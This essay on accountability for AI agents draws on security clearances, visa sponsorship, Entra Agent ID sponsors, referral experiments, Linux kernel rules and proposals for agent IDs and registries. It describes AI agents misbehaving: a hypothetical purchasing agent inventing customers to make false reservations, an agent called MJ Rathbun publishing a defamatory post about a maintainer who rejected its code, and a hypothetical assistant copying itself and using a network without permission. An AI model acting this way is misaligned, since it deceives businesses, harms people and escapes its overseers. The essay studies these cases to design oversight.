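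These numbers make the threat credible, but they don't show whether sponsors have become more careful. Revocations could rise because employers behave worse, because the Home Office inspects more of them, or because it now needs less evidence. Chell reports that since March 2026 the Home Office has been able to act on a "reasonable suspicion" that an employer is breaking the rules. This presumably catches more bad sponsors and more innocent ones. Nobody outside the Home Office can easily tell how many are innocent. In a written answer to Parliament, *Migrant Workers* (Tapp, 2025), a minister gave no figure for revocations later reversed, because collecting the data would cost too much.

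The visa system also has to deal with sponsors who abuse it. Some employers underpay foreign workers who depend on them for the right to stay, and others use visas to get people around the immigration rules. These employers won't report themselves, so the Home Office has to inspect them. A distributor that secretly told its AI agent to use false names wouldn't report itself either, so an outside body would have to inspect it.

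Another option is to judge sponsors by results. On 3 December 2026 the Home Office revoked Buckinghamshire New University's licence to sponsor foreign students. The university had failed to meet a minimum course completion rate, according to *UK Home Office revokes Buckinghamshire New University’s student sponsor licence* (Kennedy, 2026). A similar rule for AI agents might withdraw a deployer's access once its agents had caused more than a set number of incidents. This works better for a university with thousands of students than for a distributor with one AI agent, because the distributor could easily go years without an incident even if it skipped every check.

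### When the sponsor knows and doesn't report

Separating the sponsor from the official who decides on the clearance helps because the sponsor may want the employee to start soon. But the official depends on the sponsor to report how the employee behaves at work. The shooting at the Washington Navy Yard shows how that arrangement can fail.

On 16 September 2013 Aaron Alexis, a computer technician with a Secret clearance, killed twelve people at the Washington Navy Yard. Victims and families sued his employer, a subcontractor named The Experts, and *Jacobs v. Experts, Inc* (US District Court for the District of Columbia, 2016) describes their allegations. They alleged that about six weeks before the shooting, Alexis told the company that three people were following him between hotels and using an ultrasonic device to pin him to his bed, and that the company's travel coordinator worried he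 might harm someone. They also alleged that a supervisor at HP Enterprise Services, the contractor that had hired The Experts, heard a similar story from Alexis and told her own superior.

The Experts took Alexis off the job, and its security officer recorded in the government's system that he no longer needed access. Two days later, his mother told the company that he had long suffered from paranoia and needed treatment. That afternoon, the security officer restored his access. The managers thought he should rest before his next assignment. They filed no adverse report because they considered what they had heard "rumor and innuendo" and thought reporting it might violate his privacy. They then sent him to four other sites before the Navy Yard.

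The ban on reporting rumours protects employees from malicious gossip, but much of this information came directly from Alexis and the rest came from his mother, so it is hard to see it as rumour. Whatever their motives, the managers had little to gain from making a report. They could have lost a technician who had an assignment the following Monday, and the chance that not reporting would lead to a massacre must have looked tiny.

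The Navy knew that the police had arrested Alexis in 2004 for allegedly shooting out a car's tyres, but The Experts didn't, because its own checks covered only convictions. His clearance came from his time in the Navy and was still valid when The Experts hired him, because he had left less than two years before. The Experts knew about his delusions but didn't report them to the government, which could have considered them alongside the arrest.

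The court dismissed the claims that the two companies had hired Alexis negligently and were vicariously liable for his attack. It let the plaintiffs proceed only with claims that the companies had been negligent in keeping and supervising him. It said that someone who has control over another person is "not an insurer of public safety". Graf (2017) reports in *Security Provider HBC Cleared In Navy Yard Shooting Suits* that the remaining claims survived another ruling a year later. A sponsor of this kind may thus owe damages for ignoring what it knows about an employee, but not merely for sponsoring someone who turned out to be dangerous.

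### Microsoft's sponsors for AI agents

Many companies use Microsoft Entra to manage their employees' logins. Its addition, Entra Agent ID, gives AI agents their own logins and assigns people to look after them in three roles. The owner is a technical administrator, usually a developer or IT specialist, who can change the agent's settings and credentials. The sponsor is someone from the business side who answers for the agent's purpose and whether the company still needs it. The manager is the person the agent reports to in the company's hierarchy, who can request access for it but can't change or delete it.

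The distributor's head of purchasing would be the AI agent's natural sponsor. She would request an access package, which is a bundle of permissions, and give a business reason for it. Microsoft's *Add and manage owners and sponsors for agent identities and blueprints* also makes sponsors accountable for access reviews, in which someone checks whether the agent still needs its permissions. If something went wrong, she might have to decide whether the agent's behaviour was normal. She could disable the agent, or delete it in a way an owner could undo, but she couldn't change how it works.

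Only the sponsor is compulsory, though this has not always been clear. In January 2026 Microsoft wrote that each AI agent "should have" an accountable party, and in an April version of another page it described adding sponsors after the agent had been created. The current documentation requires at least one sponsor from the start, both for an individual agent and for a blueprint, the template from which a company makes many similar agents. In its training material, Microsoft says this is "not optional". *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026), a log of changes to the documentation, shows the same requirement before and after a revision in July. An AI agent may also have a separate user account for services designed for people, and that account doesn't need a sponsor.

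An employee who creates an AI agent without naming a sponsor automatically becomes its sponsor. Microsoft exempts the system's administrators from this default because they could otherwise become responsible for a large number of agents. Software that creates an AI agent on its own has to name a person or group as the sponsor. The assignment rules don't seem to require that person's agreement, so employees could become answerable for AI agents they have never heard of.

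Somebody also has to take over when a sponsor changes jobs. Microsoft advises companies to plan for this and demonstrates how a company can reassign an AI agent whose sponsor has left. The company can also name a group as sponsor, so that the agent still has a sponsor when one person leaves. But each member of the group then has a sponsor's powers, and an AI agent can have up to 100 sponsors. If the whole purchasing department sponsors the strawberry-buying agent, each member may well assume that somebody else is reading the log.

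| | US clearance | UK sponsor licence | Entra Agent ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asks for access? | The employer | The employer | Usually an employee of the deployer |
| Who decides? | The government | The government | The deployer |
| What limits access? | What the job requires | The job that the employer sponsors | The permissions the deployer grants |
| What must the sponsor keep doing? | Train, supervise and report | Pay the promised salary, keep records and report | Review access and decide whether to keep the AI agent |
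| What can the sponsor lose? | Its clearance and classified contracts | Its licence and sponsored workers | Nothing, unless the deployer adds a penalty |

Entra is therefore good at limiting access and getting it reviewed periodically, but it has no outside judge and no penalty. This makes sense for a company's own files, because the company would suffer from its own mistakes. Clearances work the same way, since the government decides who sees its own secrets. In the strawberry case, though, the packer suffers from the distributor's decision. The packer would need to be able to refuse AI agents whose sponsors it doesn't trust, so it would first have to find out who sponsors them, perhaps from a public register.

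### Can a sponsor without technical access supervise anything?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a system they barely control. A car's crumple zone protects the driver in a crash, while a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human. One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, which many people blamed on the operators. A light on their control panel showed only that a signal to close a valve had been sent, but the valve was stuck open.

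The head of purchasing could easily end up in this position. Entra makes her accountable for an AI agent she can't reconfigure, built on a model she can't inspect. She couldn't have known that it would invent customers. She could have switched it off, but to stop it only from opening accounts, she would have had to ask the owner.

Still, she can catch mistakes that the developer who owns the AI agent might miss. She knows that the distributor sells 40 tonnes of strawberries a week and has no use for 400. Spotting this requires knowledge of fruit rather than software, and she can disable the agent as soon as she notices the error. The more serious obstacle is time. If she sponsors 40 AI agents that each take 200 actions a day, reading the logs at ten seconds per action would take her 22 hours a day.

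The clearance system also puts a non-specialist in charge. Under the rules in eCFR, one senior manager remains accountable for the company's classified operations and can't delegate that accountability. But this manager must stay fully informed about those operations, has authority over everyone involved, and appoints a security officer to direct the daily work. A team leader who became an AI agent's sponsor by clicking "create" has none of these advantages.

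The US General Services Administration's *Digital Worker Identity Playbook* (2021), guidance for federal agencies that use AI agents and similar software, divides responsibility for the software between a sponsor and a custodian. The sponsor, who must be a federal employee, answers for compliance and appoints the custodian. The custodian has about the same access as the software, receives training, and tracks the software's inputs and outputs. Both acknowledge their responsibility in advance and confirm it at least once a year. For the most dangerous software, the playbook suggests a sponsor as senior as the agency's chief information officer, who would have more power than a team leader to insist on changes.

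The distributor could do the same on a smaller scale. It could alert the head of purchasing whenever an AI agent reserves more than 60 tonnes or opens a new account, and give her time to read the alerts and a custodian who can change the settings. It would then be fair to discipline her for ignoring an alert about 400 tonnes, but not for the model's deceptive behavior. Disciplining her for that would do little to make the next AI agent safer, and it might teach her to refuse useful ones. In either case, she can't pay the packer $2 million, so naming her as sponsor can't replace the distributor's own liability.

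### Vetting a person and testing a model

A background investigation is useful because reliable people mostly stay reliable, but Alexis's case shows that some don't. The government no longer depends on occasional investigations. According to DCSA, the Defense Department now runs automated checks of public and private records on people with clearances, who must also update their security questionnaire every five years.

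The distributor can test an AI agent far more thoroughly than a human buyer, although the agent has no life history to investigate. If the agent makes a false reservation in 1% of months, about 300 simulated months of buying would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A human buyer would need 25 years in the job to provide the same evidence. If the rate is only 0.2%, the test would take about 1,500 simulated months, which is still feasible for software. This assumes that the agent behaves in the simulation as it would on a real packer's website.

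Software is also easy to copy, so one test can cover every identical copy. A thousand distributors could share the cost of that test, much as federal agencies generally accept one another's clearance decisions, but their AI agents would have to be the same in every relevant way. An agent told to buy as cheaply as possible may act differently from one told to keep its suppliers happy, even if both use the same model.

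The test results may also go out of date quickly. When the vendor switches to a new model, the AI agent's behaviour may change a great deal, but it keeps the same name, login, sponsor and permissions, much as if someone else were using a cleared employee's badge.

Giving an AI agent new tools can matter as much as changing its model. An agent that can only compare prices can't empty a cold store, whatever model it uses. Security clearances suggest a way to handle this, because they separate whether a person is trustworthy from what that person needs to see. Testing the model is like investigating the person, and giving the agent a tool is like giving a cleared person a file. The sponsor should have to explain why a purchasing agent needs to open accounts, even if the model has passed every test.

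The separation is less clear for software. If the AI agent couldn't open accounts during the tests, nobody has learned whether it would open them under false names. The distributor would therefore have to repeat the tests with the tool for opening accounts and decide whether the agent needs it.

GSA's playbook uses a points system to decide how closely an agency should watch its software. The strawberry-buying agent would score about 70, which puts it in the second-highest of four classes. It would get 25 points because its work affects outside businesses, and 45 for running unattended, acting without approval, handling ordinary business data, having a standard account and connecting to both internal and external networks. If an employee had to approve every action in advance, the score would fall by only 5 points, whereas access to personal or medical data would raise it by 50. These weights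 suit an agency that is mainly worried about leaks, but they fit the packer's loss badly because that loss came from actions the agent took without asking anyone.

The playbook's timetable has a similar problem. Sponsors and custodians must renew their commitment every year, or every six months for the most dangerous software. If the vendor changes the model every two months, an annual review would examine only one version in six. The custodian is supposed to oversee any retraining, but a distributor that rents its AI agent may not know when the vendor changes the model.

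The clearance rules take a better approach by requiring reports when specific events occur. A contractor must report when its ownership changes, when it replaces a key manager, or when a cleared employee changes citizenship. Similarly, the vendor could have to warn the distributor before changing the model, and the sponsor could keep the new version disabled until it passes the tests. Urgent security fixes would need an exception. Otherwise, the distributor would have to choose between running a version with a known security flaw and ordering strawberries by phone for a few days.

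## Personal vouching: referrals, endorsements and invitations

People who vouch for someone usually pledge no money and have no formal duty to supervise. They mainly risk their reputation, though they may also lose the right to recommend anyone else. Lenders, employers and websites still rely on such recommendations, and economists have two explanations for why they might work.

### Screening and enforcement

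Vouchers may know things about a newcomer that the institution doesn't, and recommend only reliable people. Economists call this screening. Vouchers may also influence the newcomer after admission, by checking on them, helping them, or making them ashamed to let a friend down. This is enforcement, and it doesn't require special knowledge of the newcomer. For example, a mother can make sure her son gets up for work every morning even if she doesn't know whether he will be a good employee.

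Suppose 100 unknown buyers apply to the packer, and 10 of them would make false reservations. If other distributors know these buyers well enough to recommend 80% of the honest ones and only 20% of the dishonest ones, the packer gets 74 recommended buyers, of whom 2 are dishonest. Screening has cut the share of dishonest buyers from 10% to 2.7%. Now suppose the distributors can't tell which buyers are dishonest, but can shame half of the dishonest ones into behaving. The share who make false reservations then falls to 5%, even if the distributors recommend everybody.

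A packer that only sees fewer false reservations can't tell which of these happened. It would need to find out before using the same method for AI agents, because software might be easy to know but impossible to shame, or the reverse.

### Loans to friends in South Africa

Bryan, Karlan and Zinman (2015), in *Referrals*, designed an experiment to separate the two effects. They worked with Opportunity Finance South Africa, which made unsecured loans averaging about 3,500 rand ($400). Between February 2008 and July 2009 the lender gave each approved borrower a card to pass to one friend. Some cards promised the borrower up to 100 rand ($12) if the lender approved the friend's loan. Others promised the same amount only if the friend repaid on time.

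After approving a friend's loan, the lender phoned half of the referrers in each group with an unexpected change to their reward. Those who had expected money for repayment got it immediately, so they no longer had a financial reason to care whether the friend repaid. Those who had expected money only for approval learned that they would get another 100 rand if the friend repaid.

This produced groups who had chosen their friends under the same promise but later had different reasons to pressure them, so any difference in the friends' repayment between these groups is due to enforcement. It also produced groups who had chosen their friends under different promises but ended up with the same reason to pressure them, and a difference between those groups suggests screening. Of 4,408 borrowers, 430 referred someone, and 245 of the friends got loans. For the 240 loans that had come due, the share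 of friends who still owed money on the due date was as follows.

| What the referrer was paid for in the end | Chose a friend expecting money for approval | Chose a friend expecting money for repayment |
|---|---|---|
| Approval only | 20.6% | 22.6% |
| Repayment | 9.5% | 15.2% |

Giving referrers a reason to apply pressure thus reduced late repayment a lot, whichever card they had started with. Across all the groups, it cut the share of loans that the lender wrote off by about 10 percentage points. Each group had only about 60 loans, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. Social pressure is a better explanation than referrers bribing their friends with the bonus. Bryan and colleagues think bribery is unlikely because defaults fell by about 500 rand per loan and the bonus was only 100 rand.

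They found no sign of screening. Referrers who expected money if the borrower repaid seemed to try, since they chose fewer relatives and more colleagues and fellow churchgoers. But the people they chose defaulted slightly more often, if anything. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out that screening reduced write-offs by up to about 4 points. The lender had credit scores and lent only to people with steady salaried jobs, so the referrers may have known who was creditworthy without knowing anything the lender didn't.

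### Who can pick a good recruit?

Beaman and Magruder (2012), in *Who Gets the Job Referral?*, studied screening alone. In Kolkata, they paid 561 men 135 rupees ($3) each to fill in a survey and solve logic puzzles, and then offered them money to come back with a male friend or relative who would be good at the puzzles. They offered some men a fixed fee of 60, 80 or 110 rupees, and others 60 rupees plus a bonus of up to 20 or 50 rupees that depended on the friend's score. But before the friends started, the researchers told the men in the bonus groups that they would get the full bonus whatever the score. The men then had no financial reason to make their friends try harder, so the bonus could affect the scores only by changing whom the men chose to bring.

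When the fee was fixed, 13% of the men brought a colleague and 15% brought a relative. The larger bonus raised the share bringing a colleague by about 8 percentage points and lowered the share bringing a relative by about 7. Even so, the recruits were no better on average. Only men who had done well at the puzzles found better recruits, and only when the larger bonus gave them a reason to. Men who had done badly couldn't predict how their friends would perform, though they may also have known fewer people who were good at puzzles. The better recruits' age and schooling didn't explain their scores, so the men who chose them apparently knew something about them that an employer couldn't have learned from an application.

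Pallais and Sands (2016), in *Why the Referential Treatment?*, report nearly the opposite of the South African result. In three field experiments in an online labour market, they found that referrals helped predict how well people would work, even after accounting for their visible characteristics. Referred workers did particularly well when they worked directly with their referrer, but Pallais and Sands found no evidence that concern for the referrer's reputation made them work harder. One plausible reason for the difference is that the South African lender already had credit scores, while online employers know little about the strangers they hire. Borrowers in KwaZulu-Natal probably also saw their friends more often than online workers do.

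Employers can also put a referrer's pay at risk. Heath (2012), in *Why do Firms Hire using Referrals?*, surveyed 972 garment workers near Dhaka, Bangladesh, about a third of whom had found their current job through a referral. A factory has trouble punishing a careless new worker, because her pay is already close to the legal minimum and she can easily move to another factory. But it can refuse a raise to the sister who recommended her. Heath knew of no explicit contracts of this kind, but workers said a poor recruit makes the referrer look bad and may keep her from being promoted.

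Heath tested this by comparing wage histories. When one worker's wage rose by 10%, the wage of the relative she had referred rose by about 1.2 percentage points more than expected from the wages of other relatives in the same factory. This fits the theory but is weaker evidence than an experiment, because nobody assigned referrals at random. Some estimates that account for workers using the same machine or doing the same job also fall just short of statistical significance. In the same survey, only 7% of workers knew someone they would refuse to recommend because she would work badly. Referrals in these factories therefore seem to work mostly by making the recruit try harder.

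### Invitations and endorsements online

Websites use vouching to keep out spam and abuse. Lobsters, a discussion site for programmers, admits only people invited by an existing member. *Why Lobste.rs is better than Hacker News*, a blog post by a user, describes the site's public tree of who invited whom. A moderator who finds a spammer can use the tree to see who invited the spammer and which other accounts that member invited. The site's founder, stein (2023), was proud of the tree, although the site as a whole had not become what stein hoped for.

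The invitation tree makes it easy to blame a member but doesn't help that member supervise the people they invited. A user pointed this out in Lobsters' *Comments of people you've invited* (2026), a request for a page showing members what their invitees had recently posted. Without one, a member who feels responsible for ten people has to look up each of them separately.

Some people who vouch for a newcomer look at the work and may know little about the person. On arXiv, where researchers post papers before journals have reviewed them, a new author may need an endorsement from someone who has already published there in the same field. The endorser is supposed to check that the paper belongs in that field, which takes much less time than checking that it is correct. Vouching involves more work at Debian, a free operating system. A volunteer without upload rights has to find an approved developer,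 called a sponsor, to inspect, sign and upload the software package. By signing it, the sponsor becomes answerable for a package that somebody else prepared.

AI has made it harder to judge people by their work. Open-source projects let strangers propose changes to their code, and the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto argues that for over twenty years the effort this took was enough to filter out most unqualified people. AI tools now let anyone produce plausible code without understanding it. A project that uses Hashimoto's tool *Vouch* (2026), published under the name mitchellh, keeps a list of approved contributors and can automatically close proposals from everyone else. The maintainers, who run the project, can also denounce someone, which blocks that person.

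Each project decides what a newcomer must do to get approval. According to It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem*, an introduction can be enough. A maintainer who approves someone on that basis has very little private knowledge of them and probably no influence over them. The requirement may still slightly deter somebody who sends automated proposals to 500 projects and doesn't want to write 500 introductions, though an AI agent can write those too. Vouch also lets bots through without approval, so projects have to control automated accounts another way.

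### Signing for code that an AI wrote

The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers, has a stricter rule. Contributors have long had to add a "Signed-off-by" line to each change to certify that they have the right to submit it under the project's licence. The kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents to add this line, because only humans can legally certify this. The human who submits the code must review everything the AI wrote, ensure it complies with the licence, sign it, and take full responsibility for it.

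Further rules apply to AI assistants that look for bugs. The assistant should try to reproduce any bug that isn't trivial, write a fix, test it, and state what it couldn't test. It must never send the report, but must leave it for a person to review. Maintainers wrote these rules because they were wasting too much time on unverified reports, many of them wrong.

An earlier version of the Linux kernel rules also asked contributors to name the AI tool and model version in an "Assisted-by" line. In July 2026 Jeff Layton, a kernel developer, proposed dropping this. He argued that not everyone followed the rule, that it gave AI companies free advertising, and that nobody was sure what the information was for (quoted in a reply on the project's mailing list, Pinchart 2026). Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior maintainers, objected in the same discussion, saying he wanted to know when a contributor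 had used AI so he could review the code accordingly. He wrote that if contributors lied to him about it, "that's on them".

Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, reported that the developers had agreed by October to drop the requirement. Maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a change, but the explanation can go in the covering message instead of the permanent log of changes. LPAR, a critic, complains in the blog post *Corporate Linux* (2026) that it will then be hard to tell whether AI-written code caused a defect. This is a loss for anyone who wants to learn which models write bad code, but it doesn't weaken the signature, because the signer is responsible whether or not an AI helped.

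The rule suits code because a person can read a change before it has any effect, and maintainers usually read it again. The signer vouches for this piece of work and doesn't have to predict what the AI will do later. The distributor could copy the rule by having an employee sign every reservation over 60 tonnes. Applying it to hundreds of small decisions a day would be much harder because nobody has time to read them.

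### Recommending an AI agent

Suppose the packer asks for a reference, and another distributor replies that it has used the same AI agent for six months without trouble. How useful this is depends partly on how common the trouble is. If the agent often paid late, six months would be long enough to notice. False reservations are rarer. An agent that makes one in 1% of months has a 94% chance of making none in six months, and an agent with a rate of 0.2% has a 99% chance. If the packer had thought the two rates equally likely, the reference should raise its confidence that the agent has the lower rate from 50% to only 51%.

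Thirty such distributors would have 180 months of combined experience. If none had seen a false reservation, the packer's confidence should rise to about 81%, provided all thirty told the truth and ran the AI agent with similar instructions and tools. By then the packer is using a shared database of incidents and no longer needs to rely on anyone's personal judgment.

An update makes the record less useful. If the vendor changes the model every two months, at most 60 of the 180 months involve the current model, and those support only 62% confidence. The earlier months are still some evidence, since a vendor that has released several safe versions may well release another. But a reference for an AI agent should name the model version and the tools, as the kernel's old "Assisted-by" line did, and lapse when either changes.

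Private knowledge of a person is valuable partly because nobody else can easily get it. An employer can't watch a job applicant for ten years, but a neighbour may have done so. An independent laboratory can test software in simulations, and the results will probably be more informative than the other distributor's impressions. The Kolkata results are another reason to be careful, because men who were bad at the task couldn't tell who would be good at it. A fruit distributor that has never tested an AI agent for deception may be a poor judge of whether the agent deceives people.

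The other distributor may know a lot more about the company behind the AI agent than about the agent itself. It might know that the head of purchasing reads her alerts, that the company pays its debts, and that the company rang a supplier to apologise the last time its software made a mistake. It makes more sense to vouch for the company than for the software, because a laboratory can't easily test these things and they don't change when the vendor updates the model.

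The same is true of social pressure. Friends in South Africa presumably repaid because they would have been embarrassed to meet the person who had recommended them. An AI agent doesn't meet anyone, and it has no job to lose. A deployer could write in its instructions that another company's reputation depends on the agent's conduct. This might affect what the agent does, as any change of instructions might, but it should be tested in a simulation before anyone relies on it. The people at the distributor can feel embarrassed, though, and they can switch the agent off. If the company that recommended them complains about a string of invented customers, they have good reason to act quickly.

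For this to happen, the voucher has to find out about the invented customers in time. The packer could send each voucher a monthly summary of what the companies it recommended had reserved, bought and cancelled, like the page the Lobsters user asked for. The voucher also has to want future dealings with the distributor and the packer, so a company about to leave the fruit trade has no reason to make the call.

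### Bought references and invented friends

A reference that opens doors is worth money, so some people will sell one. A voucher who cares only about money will sell whenever the price is higher than

m · t · L

where m is the chance that the newcomer misbehaves, t is the chance that anyone connects this with the voucher, and L is what the voucher then loses. Suppose a distributor's good name with packers is worth $20,000 to it, 10% of newcomers misbehave, and packers remember who recommended them half of the time. The distributor then expects to lose $1,000 on each reference and will sell one for anything above that. If a public tree recorded every reference, t would rise to 1 and the minimum price to $2,000. Someone who stands to make $50,000 from false reservations would still pay it, and a distributor that suspected this would simply charge more.

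Companies can also trade references without payment. Two distributors that recommend each other's AI agents both gain access, and each has a reason to stay silent about the other's mistakes. A reader can spot such pairs in a public tree, but can't tell them from two honest companies that know each other well.

Vouch lets projects accept one another's lists, so honest contributors don't have to introduce themselves repeatedly, but a single careless approval or unfair denunciation can spread to many projects. Its standard list has no separate field for who approved each person, so other projects may have trouble telling whom to blame. A programmer who posts as rosslazer, in *Show HN*, has combined these public lists into a score that gives more weight to approvals from projects with more stars from users. The plan is to let projects use this score to approve contributors automatically. Anyone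 who can buy stars for a worthless project could then manufacture approvals.

False identities make all this easier. The strawberry-buying AI agent invented several customers, and could just as easily have had them recommend one another. An attacker can defeat a scheme that counts recommendations by creating more accounts. Limiting how many newcomers each trusted member can bring in, directly or indirectly, is safer. Suppose each member of a distributors' association can admit up to four newcomers, and anyone those newcomers admit counts towards the same limit. An attacker who fools one member gets at most four accounts, however many names it invents. To get 20 accounts, it has to fool five members. The limit also restricts honest members, who may know more than four companies worth admitting.

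### Newcomers who know nobody

Even good screening turns away honest people. In the example of 100 buyers, the distributors recommended 72 of the 90 honest ones, so the other 18 couldn't buy strawberries. They may have been new to the trade, from another country, or unknown to the distributors.

People also tend to recommend others like themselves. *Do Job Networks Disadvantage Women?* describes a recruitment drive for a company in Malawi in which men referred few women, although they could find qualified women when the researchers asked for them. Women didn't refer enough well-qualified women to make up for this. Paying the men according to their recruits' performance didn't lead them to refer more women, which suggests that people who vouch for a newcomer don't look outside their usual contacts just because they have a financial stake in the newcomer's performance.

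If packers accepted only AI agents that came with a recommendation, established distributors and vendors would have a similar advantage. A new vendor with a safer product would have no customers to recommend it, and couldn't get customers without a recommendation. Packers could reduce this problem by accepting a good test result or a bond in place of a reference, or by letting unknown buyers start small. A buyer that can reserve only 5 tonnes can cost the packer at most $25,000, and it can earn a higher limit by buying what it reserves. But the packer has to know that each new account belongs to a different buyer, because someone with 80 fake accounts could still reserve all 400 tonnes.

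## Linking each AI agent to someone who answers for it

In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun offered a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. Shambaugh, one of the volunteers who maintain matplotlib, rejected it. The project accepts new code only if a human who understands it is involved, and it had labelled this task a "good first issue" (Willison, 2026). In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh describes how the agent then searched the internet for information about him and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice, insecurity and hypocrisy, mixing invented details with real ones.

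Shambaugh couldn't find out who was behind the AI agent. It ran on OpenClaw, free software that people had installed on hundreds of thousands of personal computers, so no company could switch it off. Joining Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, required only an unverified account on X.

The operator came forward in mid-February, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, but stayed anonymous and called it a social experiment. The operator had switched between models from several companies, so no single company saw everything the agent did. When the agent reported a comment, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me", and left it running for six days after the attack. Shambaugh puts the chance that the agent wrote the post without the operator's direction or approval at 75%, the chance that the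 operator directed or approved the attack at 20%, and the chance that a human was pretending to be an AI agent at 5%. He asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its account went quiet, but he still had nobody to sue because the operator was anonymous.

Every kind of sponsorship fails when nobody can identify who answers for the AI agent. Shambaugh can't claim damages from an employer he can't name, or collect on a bond he can't find. Nobody can take away an unknown operator's access to other projects, or think less of whoever recommended the agent. The link doesn't have to work every time, though. If packers traced every false reservation, the distributor's checks would cost it $10,000 a month and save it $16,000 a month in damages. A solvent, strictly liable distributor will therefore pay for the checks if packers trace more than 62.5% of incidents.

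### Why AI agents are hard to trace

*How to Count AIs* opens with an invented case, set in 2030, in which a householder lets an AI assistant speed up the home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults a service that runs on another company's model, and sends out cheap open-source AI agents to test nearby networks. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the house has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The open-source agents no longer exist, the companies' assistants all report that they stayed within their instructions, and nobody recognises the agent that approved the connection.

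Each company in this story holds only part of the record, and some of the participants vanished when the job was done. Even an AI agent that lasts for years may have its model, instructions and memory replaced in turn until only its name is left. People who make or use an AI agent will also generally prefer its actions to be hard to trace, because they risk liability for what it does. The distributor may not have meant to hide from the packer, but it still benefits from the invented names.

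### From an identifier to a person

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), on which much of the later work builds, proposes giving an identifier to each instance of an AI system. An instance is roughly one conversation or one running copy, and two copies of the same product can behave very differently. The identifier would work like an aircraft's tail number, which lets an inspector look up the history of one particular Boeing 747. It would come with a description of the system, a record of past incidents, and links to any AI agents that created this one or that it created. An ordinary login token works at only one service, so if that service cancels it, the operator of the next service won't know that it is dealing with the same AI agent.

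The links between parent and child AI agents matter most when an agent splits up its work. In one example, a criminal's AI agent creates several others, perhaps through different companies, and each makes scam calls. The telephone company records each caller's ID, so the police can trace any of the calls back to the original agent and its user. A careful criminal could avoid some of these links, for example by copying text by hand from one conversation into another.

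An AI agent's identifier is little use to a victim unless it leads to someone with legal duties. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) call making this link identity binding. Somebody verifies the identity of a person or company and attaches it to the AI agent or its actions, much as a vehicle register links a number plate to a driver. That person or company is not necessarily liable for everything the AI agent does, but the victim knows whom to contact first.

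The distributor would next have to show what it had authorised. *How to Count AIs* describes how it could do this with a private key, a secret code for making signatures that anyone can check and nobody else can forge. The distributor would sign a permission for its AI agent to reserve up to 40 tonnes of strawberries a week until the end of the season. If the agent started a helper to compare prices, the agent would sign a narrower permission that didn't allow the helper to reserve anything. Every reservation would carry these signatures. The packer could keep them and trace them back to the distributor, even after the distributor had deleted both programs.

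Before accepting a reservation, the packer's website would have to check that nobody had altered the ID, that the claimed issuer had issued it, and that the AI agent presenting it wasn't using a copy of another agent's ID. It would also check whether the distributor had withdrawn the permission. Browsers make similar checks in a fraction of a second whenever they connect to a secure website. If several packers complained about the same ID, the distributor could revoke it everywhere at once.

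With such a system, the website would have rejected any reservation above 40 tonnes, as a card terminal rejects a payment above the cardholder's limit, so the packer would have lost at most $200,000. But an AI agent that reserved 40 tonnes at each of ten packers could still cause $2 million of harm, unless the packers shared a running total of its reservations.

The packer may also want to know whether the AI agent is safe. Chan, Wei and colleagues suggest attaching safety certificates to agents, but warn that certifiers can be incompetent or captured by the companies they certify. TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often didn't check them at all, and one study found that the sites it certified were less trustworthy than uncertified ones.

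A more basic problem is that the strawberry-buying AI agent didn't disclose that it was software. It filled in the forms as several new customers, so a website that asks only AI agents for credentials wouldn't have asked it for any. Chan, Kolt and colleagues suggest demanding an ID from anyone who fails a test for being human, but they accept that software is getting better at passing these tests. The packer could instead verify every buyer, which seems reasonable for an order of 400 tonnes of fruit, but a website would have much less reason to verify everyone who wants to comment.

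### Registration as a condition of doing business

Chan, Kolt and colleagues recommended only limited trials, mainly where AI agents make large payments or contact people, and wanted services to stay open to AI agents without an ID. *Law at the Speed of AI*, published in November 2026, goes much further by proposing to make registration a condition of taking part in the economy.

The proposal addresses a gap in existing technical standards, which can prove that an AI agent exists and that somebody gave it access, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether that person could validly authorise what it did. Even a sponsor named in Microsoft's Entra has a role only inside the company using Entra. Under the proposal, an independent legal registry would list each AI agent as a legal object tied to one or more identified people or companies. Each entry would include legal terms that software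 can evaluate while the AI agent is acting, using the law in force at that moment. Organisations would admit only registered AI agents, and a "legal kill switch" would end an AI agent's authority.

Software can easily enforce a limit of 40 tonnes. But software that has to decide instantly whether an account in another name amounts to deceit will sometimes get it wrong, since judges may disagree about that even after months of argument. Nobody yet knows how well the scheme would work, and the proposal lists empirical validation among its open questions.

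*How to Count AIs* also concludes that registration will eventually have to be compulsory, because voluntary checks leave too many gaps. Some victims, such as a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car, never chose to deal with the AI. Some businesses would rather not know who their customers are, because checks take time and drive customers away, and others take part in fraud themselves. The article therefore proposes requiring AI agents to have credentials for economically significant actions, and requiring businesses to verify them, as banks verify their customers. A business that failed to verify an agent might share liability for the harm. Under such a rule, a packer that let unverified strangers reserve its whole stock would presumably lose part of its own claim. A lighter version would cover only risky fields such as finance and health care.

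### What a registry can't reach

Registration can be enforced only where an AI agent needs something from a business that follows the rules, such as a payment, a phone line or rented computing power. MJ Rathbun needed little more than an account on a code-hosting site and somewhere to publish its blog. The code-hosting site could have asked for credentials. But anyone with a suitable computer can download an open-weight model and start an AI agent without asking permission, and the company that trained the model can't see what the agent does or switch it off. An operator who refuses to register can still use such an agent to harass people or attack their computers.

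Shutting such operators out of legitimate markets would at least make their AI agents less profitable, though it would also create work for hobbyists who have done nothing wrong. Chan, Kolt and colleagues suggest a free, automatic ID service for people who run their own AI agents, modelled on Let's Encrypt, which issues security certificates to websites. Without such a service, these people would be locked out or have to use a large provider. But Let's Encrypt checks only that an applicant controls a web address, and an ID service that checked no more than that would issue many IDs with no identifiable person behind them.

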